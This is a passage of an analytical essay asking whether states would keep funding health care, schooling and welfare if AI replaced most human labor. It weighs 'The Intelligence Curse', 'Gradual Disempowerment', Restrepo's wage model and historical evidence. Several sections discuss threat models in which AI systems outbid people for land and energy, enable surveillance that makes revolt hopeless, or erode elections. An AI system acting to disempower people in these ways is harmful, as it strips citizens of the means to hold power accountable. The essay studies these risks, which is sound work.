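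The courts may soon require South Africa to expand its SRD grant. The country's constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, within the state's available resources. The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants used this right to challenge the grant's rules, and in January 2025 the High Court found several of them invalid. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and gradually increase the payment. The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury told the appeal judges in August that the expansion could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons also reports that one judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. GroundUp gives a lower Treasury estimate, an increase from about R36 billion to R74 billion, with between 3 and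 13 million more people qualifying.

The court had not ruled by late November 2026. If it upholds the order and the government obeys, a constitutional right will have at least doubled what the state owes to unemployed adults. It would be hard to credit the constitution's text alone, since organized campaigners brought the case. In their later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg conclude that rights are most effective when organizations such as unions, churches and parties can use them to defend themselves. People with a right to health care usually have no such organization.

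### Who pays

None of this evidence shows what states would do if almost nobody worked, because the people they support now live among people who work. Pensioners used to work, children will work later, and most people with disabilities have relatives who work and vote. In nearly every rich country, the workers whose taxes support these groups outnumber them. A state can afford to support a minority with the majority's taxes, and the majority may agree because its members expect to join the minority one day.

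The objection is largely right about pensions. Rich countries had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and will have 52 by 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). Over the same 25 years, the OECD projects that pension spending will grow only from about 9 to 10 percent of GDP. Dividing these shares by the number of old people per working-age adult gives the average pension spending per old person, relative to what the economy produces per working-age adult:

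$$\frac{0.09}{0.33} \approx 0.27, \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.52} \approx 0.19.$$

So spending per old person would fall by about three-tenths on this measure, partly because people would retire later. As the number of people to support grows, governments plan to give each of them a smaller share and have them work longer. Governments could not have them work longer if machines did the work. But the problem arises because there are too few workers to produce what everyone needs, and labor-replacing AI would presumably end that shortage.

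The objection applies less to lifelong care for people with severe disabilities. This care can't be deferred pay or an investment in future output, and it often goes to people who can neither vote nor protest. It shows that voters will pay a good deal to support people who produce nothing, but those people are few, and their parents and carers can speak for them.

South Africa is the best response to the point about minorities, because most working-age adults there have no job. Many have never had one, and the state still supports more people than the economy employs. It has done this under governments that had to win elections, and it has paid working-age adults very little. But taxes on wages, profits and shopping fund the grants, so a shrinking group of workers still has some say over them.

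The Gulf monarchies are far more generous to their citizens, but they have few citizens to support. No country has yet had to support a large majority of its people from the income of machines that a few people own.

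## The argument that provision would wither, tested motive by motive

In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by Edge, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that twentieth-century medicine reached nearly everybody because every healthy person was a possible soldier and factory worker. Armies no longer need millions of riflemen. If employers stop needing most workers too, Harari thought, mass medicine might decline, though he added that this was "not a prophecy". Nation Africa's *Is inequality about to get worse?* says more bluntly that governments "didn't educate and vaccinate to be nice".

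In an interview with Thompson (2017), *The Post-Human World*, Harari said that Scandinavia might keep welfare out of habit. He was more worried about Nigeria, China and South Africa, where he thought governments provided services mostly to make the country richer. South Africa is a weak example, because it expanded its welfare grants while its mines were cutting jobs.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) turned the worry into an argument about incentives. They say states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power. Labor-replacing AI removes the first reason. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the school. They expect this curse to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states, because AI doesn't run out as oil does and could replace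 soldiers and officials as well as workers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related claim about institutions in general in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States serve people partly because people vote, but also because states need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers or police. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. They think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a state without it.

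Paglayan's 2022 article argues that rulers built schools because they feared rebels. It has been cited as evidence that universal schooling was a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, but a state could go on fearing rebels long after it had stopped needing workers. The article therefore gives less support to a link between schooling and labor than the citation suggests.

### From a lost motive to a lost service

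Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States fund provision largely because healthy, educated people produce taxable output and profit, and can fight.
2. AI will do nearly all paid work, and most of the fighting, better or more cheaply than people.
3. States and elites will therefore lose these reasons to fund provision.
4. Their other reasons are too weak to pay for it, or will fade at the same time.
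5. When nobody powerful has enough reason to keep a service, the service eventually ends.
6. So provision will wither.

The argument is persuasive mainly because states would lose their labor and military motives for funding health and education, which does follow if AI becomes capable enough. But it doesn't follow that the services would end unless the remaining motives are too weak to sustain the funding, and habit and vested interests would only delay its loss.

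How much the loss of one motive matters depends on what the others add up to. In the village example, the school costs 10,000 coins per child and brings the treasury 8,000 and the estates 4,000. Suppose it is also worth 3,000 to the government in public order and 6,000 in votes, for a total of 21,000, more than twice the cost. Without the 12,000 that comes from the villagers' work, only 9,000 remains, so a purely self-interested government closes the school. If the votes were worth 8,000, the remaining total would be 11,000 and the school would stay open. The historical evidence shows that most states had several motives, which is a reason to doubt that labor was the main one, but it can't show whether the others would have been enough without it.

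### Wages might not disappear

Even the loss of the labor motive might be incomplete. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. Output in the long run tends to

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the amount of computing power, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the computing power it would take to do one such person's work, and $A$ is what a unit of computing power produces. (Jobs that aren't worth automating count for a little less than this.) A worker earns about $A c_s$, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. If it would take 50,000 coins' worth of computing a year to do someone's job, that person earns about 50,000 coins, whether the economy is twice as large as today's or a thousand times as large. Labor's share of income therefore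 tends to zero while wages stay where they are.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as before, though individual workers can still lose a great deal. If the group earned less, some workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. The result fails if AI competes with people for something in fixed supply, such as land, because workers in the zone might not be able to afford the land they need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy.

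Restrepo's equation has the same form as the machine-substitution version of the Galor and Moav model, so owners gain nothing from other people's schooling. The treasury might still gain. If schooling raises a villager's wage as much as it used to, the state still collects its 8,000 coins, but the estates no longer gain their 4,000, so a school that used to come out 2,000 ahead now loses 2,000. Raising the tax rate from a fifth of earnings to slightly more than a quarter would make the school profitable again.

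Whether schooling would still raise people's earnings depends on what the school teaches. Restrepo suggests that care work, hospitality and therapy might take enormous amounts of computing power to imitate. Arithmetic takes almost none, so a child who learned only arithmetic might earn no more than one who had never been to school. But Restrepo also writes that nobody would notice if half the population stopped working, and even a school that paid for itself would add almost nothing to the budget of a state that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

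### The other motives without labor

For each motive, the table shows whether it depends on citizens being productive, what else might remove it, and what it would still lead states to pay for if machines did nearly all the work.

| Motive | Needs productive citizens? | What else could remove it | What it would still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and tax | Yes | Importing adults whom other countries have trained | Lessons that still raise taxable wages, perhaps a search for rare talent |
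| Soldiers | No, but it needs people who can fight | Autonomous weapons, small professional armies | Training for a few recruits, some insurance against a long war |
| Order | No | Surveillance, armed drones, cheaper propaganda | Lessons in loyalty, somewhere to keep teenagers, cash after riots |
| Protection from disease | No, though the rich mix less with people they don't employ | Isolation, private vaccines and treatments | Clean water, sewers, vaccination, outbreak monitoring |
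| Political support | No, though the power to strike helps | The end of fair elections, a ruler who needs few supporters | Whatever voters or possible rebels want most, often pensions and health care |
| Citizens' own good | No | Leaders who don't care, rivals who force them to spend elsewhere | Anything, including care for the dying |

The main threat to provision is that one technology could weaken several motives at once. In the past, losing one motive usually didn't affect the others. But an AI system that can replace an accountant can probably also read everyone's messages, so it could reduce both the state's need for workers and its fear of unrest.

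Drago and Laine dismiss Oman as a model. They accept that a frightened ruler may build clinics, but they expect repression to return once the danger passes. They also think surveillance and drones would let future rulers deal with rebels before they became dangerous. Oman is poor evidence for a return to neglect, since it kept expanding its services after the rebels were gone, but the point about surveillance is stronger.

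*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a bargain in which an elite redistributes just enough to everyone else to make revolt not worth the risk. Because the threat of revolt comes and goes, people can't trust promises made under that threat unless the elite fixes them in institutions such as the vote or constitutional social rights. In this model, a security system that made revolt hopeless would let the elite cut redistribution to nothing, unless the elite had already given such institutions real power.

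Harari told Kahneman that superfluous people could cause trouble but not change anything, and pointed out that medieval peasant uprisings all failed. But a revolt can fail and still get results. The rebels of Atacama lost their war, and the government that beat them then built schools across their province. To remove the order motive, AI would have to make revolts neither frightening nor expensive for rulers.

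Elections matter more than revolts in rich countries. The basic-income advocate Santens, in *Won't basic income give too much power to whomever distributes it?*, points to retired Americans. They already depended on the state for pensions and health care when Congress added Medicare Part D, which helps pay for prescription drugs. Santens argues that this dependence did not make them powerless, because they vote in large numbers and have time for politics.

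This is a good reply to the claim that people need economic value to win benefits. It is a weaker reply to the fear that elections themselves rest on ordinary people's economic and military value, because retired Americans vote in a country where most adults under 65 work. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less and less as politicians come to rely on AI systems to choose, write and interpret laws. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention.

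Oil again provides the closest thing to a test. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. If AI income works the same way, voters in Denmark or Canada have a decent chance of keeping their hospitals. People in countries without fair elections would depend on their rulers to fund services out of fear or kindness.

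### A tenth of the share

Provision could become much easier to afford. Say a government spends 12 percent of output on health care and education, which is about what rich countries spend. If output grows by a factor $g$ and the real cost of the services by a factor $c$, their new share of output is

$$12\% \times \frac{c}{g}.$$

If output grows tenfold and the services cost the same, their share of output falls from 12 percent to 1.2 percent. If their cost triples, the share is 3.6 percent. They would have to become ten times as expensive to take up 12 percent again.

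Education and health costs have risen with economic growth partly because schools and hospitals have to compete for staff. A teacher can't teach many more children than a teacher could 50 years ago, but has to be paid roughly what other employers now offer. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If wages stopped following growth, as in Restrepo's model, this source of rising costs would disappear, and AI could also take over some of the work. New treatments would still add to costs, because people want them as soon as they exist.

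Even if services become cheap relative to income, someone has to be willing to pay for them. Suppose output is 100, owners of capital receive 40 of it, and the services cost 12. If everyone pays tax at the same rate, owners contribute 4.8. If output then grows to 1,000 and labor's share falls almost to zero, while the services still cost 12, owners pay nearly all of it. This takes only 1.2 percent of their income instead of 12 percent, but it is two and a half times as much money as before, and it goes to people whose work no longer earns the owners anything. An owner who cares a little about strangers will think this worth paying, but one who doesn't care at all, and has nothing to fear from them, will find even 1.2 percent too much. Most billionaires today don't pay for a few thousand hip operations, though they could easily afford to.

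*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges this gap. The simulation assumes that a government can impose and collect a levy on the owners of automated production, but the paper identifies politics as the real constraint. An owner can lobby against the levy or threaten to leave, and the owner's home government may retaliate.

In a later essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine consider whether abundance might solve the problem. They accept that it would cushion people but argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A state that spent money on its people would fall behind one that spent it on AI.

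How far a country that pays for provision falls behind depends on whether the cost of provision keeps up with growth. In an invented example, two countries start equally rich, and each grows every year by half the share of output that it invests. One pays for health care and schools, invests 40 percent of its output and grows by 20 percent a year. The other pays for neither and invests the money it saves.

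| Cost of provision in the first country | How much larger the second country becomes |
|---|---|
| Always 12 percent of output | More than four times as large after 30 years |
| Always 1.2 percent of output | About 16 percent larger after 30 years |
| 1.2 percent at first, then fixed in real terms | About 3 percent larger, however long they compete |

Competition would put severe pressure on provision if its cost stayed at today's share of output. It would put very little on it if people were content with a fixed standard of care, because the economy would outgrow the cost and the burden would soon become trivial. A government could easily lose 3 percent of output through a bad tax or a failed weapons program. The pressure would be greatest in the early years, before the extra output arrived.

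### Why hospitals might outlast colleges

Health care has the best chance of surviving, because people want it whether or not it helps them work. In 2007 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued that this is why health spending takes a growing share of income as countries get richer. People who already own two cars gain little from a third, but they value another year of life as much as the one before. Hall and Jones thought the United States could reasonably spend more than 30 percent of its GDP on health by the middle of the century.

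Their argument concerns what people will pay for their own lives. It implies that owners of AI companies would spend a fortune on their own health and that voters would demand good care for themselves, but it doesn't cover what owners would pay for anyone else. Harari made a less comforting point about the direction of research. He argued that healing the sick tends toward equality because it brings people up to a common standard of health, whereas upgrading healthy people has no such standard, so the rich can always buy more. Still, once a drug exists, another dose usually costs little to make, and the same would be true of an AI doctor, so refusing basic care to a large population would save very little money.

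Much schooling is more at risk, because governments defend universities, vocational colleges and the later years of secondary school largely by pointing to jobs, and students often attend for the same reason. Primary school has more support that doesn't depend on jobs. Parents want their children to read, voters expect it, and parents without jobs would still want a few hours of childcare. A state might therefore keep funding schools for young children long after it had stopped subsidizing accountancy degrees.

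Schools could also change what they teach before anyone closed them. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner dividing pupils' time between skills when AI can both teach a skill and replace the people who have it. A naive planner sees only that AI teaches the skill well, and gives it more time. A better-informed planner also sees that the skill's wage is falling and that teaching it takes time from other skills, including non-cognitive ones. The gap between the two plans widens as AI improves. So the right response to automation is to teach different things while some skills still pay, but changing the curriculum no longer helps when no skill pays.

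Income support would become more necessary as other provision became less useful to the state, and it would also cost the most. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, treats mass unemployment as uncertain but considers it highly plausible that workers will become much poorer relative to owners. Suppose wages were 60 out of an output of 100, then vanished as output grew to 1,000. Replacing them at their old level would cost 60, or 6 percent of the new output. But if people expected their incomes to grow with the economy, as wages roughly have in the past, it would cost 600, which would leave voters and owners a wide range to fight over.

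The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that voters and politicians worry about generous benefits because they discourage work, which matters less when work is worth less. The article makes this conditional on American democracy surviving. Politicians may also be slow to notice that work has lost value. The 2025 law that cut Medicaid spending requires many adults on the program to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by January 2027. If jobs disappeared while such rules stayed in force, people would lose their health coverage because they had lost their jobs, even if nobody had decided to abandon them.

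Job losses would probably not hit everyone at once. If technology rather than computing power limits automation, Restrepo's model predicts sudden falls in pay for one occupation after another, while people in jobs that AI can't yet do earn unusually high wages. Translators might ask for help while nurses and plumbers were doing very well. By the time a majority needed support, the first groups could have spent years on benefits designed for a small and unpopular minority.

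### Replies to the intelligence curse

Several critics doubt the comparison between AI and oil income. When Drago and Laine posted *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show what resource income does. Drago and Laine replied by quoting the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions, so that states living off the same export come to resemble each other. But Karl made an exception for countries that had built a capable state before the export began, which covers every rich democracy that might soon live off AI. The exception weakens the comparison for countries like Sweden, but not for poorer countries with weak administrations.

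Supporters of the argument sometimes overstate the oil evidence, too. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But Eibl and Hertog describe Oman as one of the great successes in reducing child deaths. Oman therefore doesn't support the case for an early tax, though acting early might still be wise because a tax is easier to pass while workers have bargaining power.

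Another commenter thought the economic forces were too weak and slow to worry about, compared with an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. They treated propaganda as a separate problem, which their essays address only in passing. The point about coups and lobbying seems right, but if a coup ended provision, the cause would be the new rulers' power and indifference. The loss of the labor motive would only have removed one restraint on them.

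Drago and Laine also accept that incentives don't fully determine what happens, and that culture and institutions change slowly. Their evidence that incentives eventually prevail comes from very long stretches of history. When weapons were made of scarce bronze, a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield, and power became concentrated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. In their view, states can't freely choose how to treat people, because states with uncompetitive arrangements lose to more competitive ones. The example fits the general pattern of military power, but such changes took centuries. If a welfare state lasted even a hundred years after the end of work, people would have time to change the incentives, although faster technology might also speed up this selection between states.

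*The Intelligence Curse* gives a more hopeful counterargument to its own thesis in an earlier essay. It argues that states came to care more about people because of Enlightenment ideas, greater wealth and better incentives. AI would damage the incentives but add enormously to the wealth, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. The essay nevertheless expresses doubt that states would share wealth equally, citing the book *The Great Leveler* for the finding that large falls in inequality have come from mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from peaceful political choice. That is a reason to expect an unequal society, but provision doesn't require equality. A country in which a few families owned nearly everything could still vaccinate every child for a tiny fraction of its output.

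The most general objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička says that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse. People who expected to lose their livelihoods would organize, and others would organize against them. This could happen well before AI was able to replace them, while they could still strike.

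Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so people would lose the means to resist at about the same time as they lost their jobs. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that better institutions would not be stable on their own, and that people also need technology that keeps them economically useful. Neither answer deals fully with timing. Workers still earn about half of American income and elect the government. If they saw the danger in time, they would have far more power to secure their future provision than their grandchildren might have to defend it. Jedlička claims only that a smooth decline is unlikely, not that workers would win.

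### Early signs

Some governments have responded to AI by teaching it. Beijing has required schools to give at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025. The United Arab Emirates introduced the subject from kindergarten upward in the same school year, and Estonia began giving older secondary pupils access to AI tools. These governments evidently still expect to need skilled workers. A state that funds education because it needs workers would be expected to do this while AI makes them more useful, so these policies are little evidence of what governments would do if AI replaced workers.

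Under its ten-year plan, published in July 2025, England's health service would have fewer staff in 2035 than a 2023 plan had projected, partly because AI is supposed to save staff time. This is a bet that care can be made cheaper, and it would suggest that provision was withering only if the government cut staff and patients got worse treatment.

American law ties some education funding to wages. Under the 2025 budget law, a degree program can lose access to federal student loans if its graduates typically earn less than people who didn't go to college. If AI took over graduates' jobs before jobs that don't require a degree, such as plumbing, the rule could cut off one program after another without a new vote in Congress. But because the rule compares two groups of workers, it wouldn't cut off programs if everyone's wages collapsed together.

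Enrollment in computer science has been falling in the United States, although undergraduate enrollment as a whole has not. Kulveit and colleagues predicted something like this, which they called "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people stop learning a skill when they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines can't do the job yet. AI is probably part of the reason for the decline, but hiring cuts at technology companies would have put students off anyway. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities fell by about half within several years, and later rose far above its old peak.

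Students who switch from programming to nursing still want an education, so falling enrollment in one subject is not evidence that the state is withdrawing. It would be more worrying if young people stopped studying altogether. Many public colleges receive funding based on enrollment, so their budgets could shrink if fewer 18-year-olds chose to enroll, long before the government decided that the country no longer needed graduates.

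Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Drago and Laine expect the curse to take hold as other countries' revenue comes to resemble Norway's and Saudi Arabia's. Such a shift would show that a government depended less on its people's work, but not that it had stopped caring for them, since Norway still provides for its citizens despite its oil revenue.
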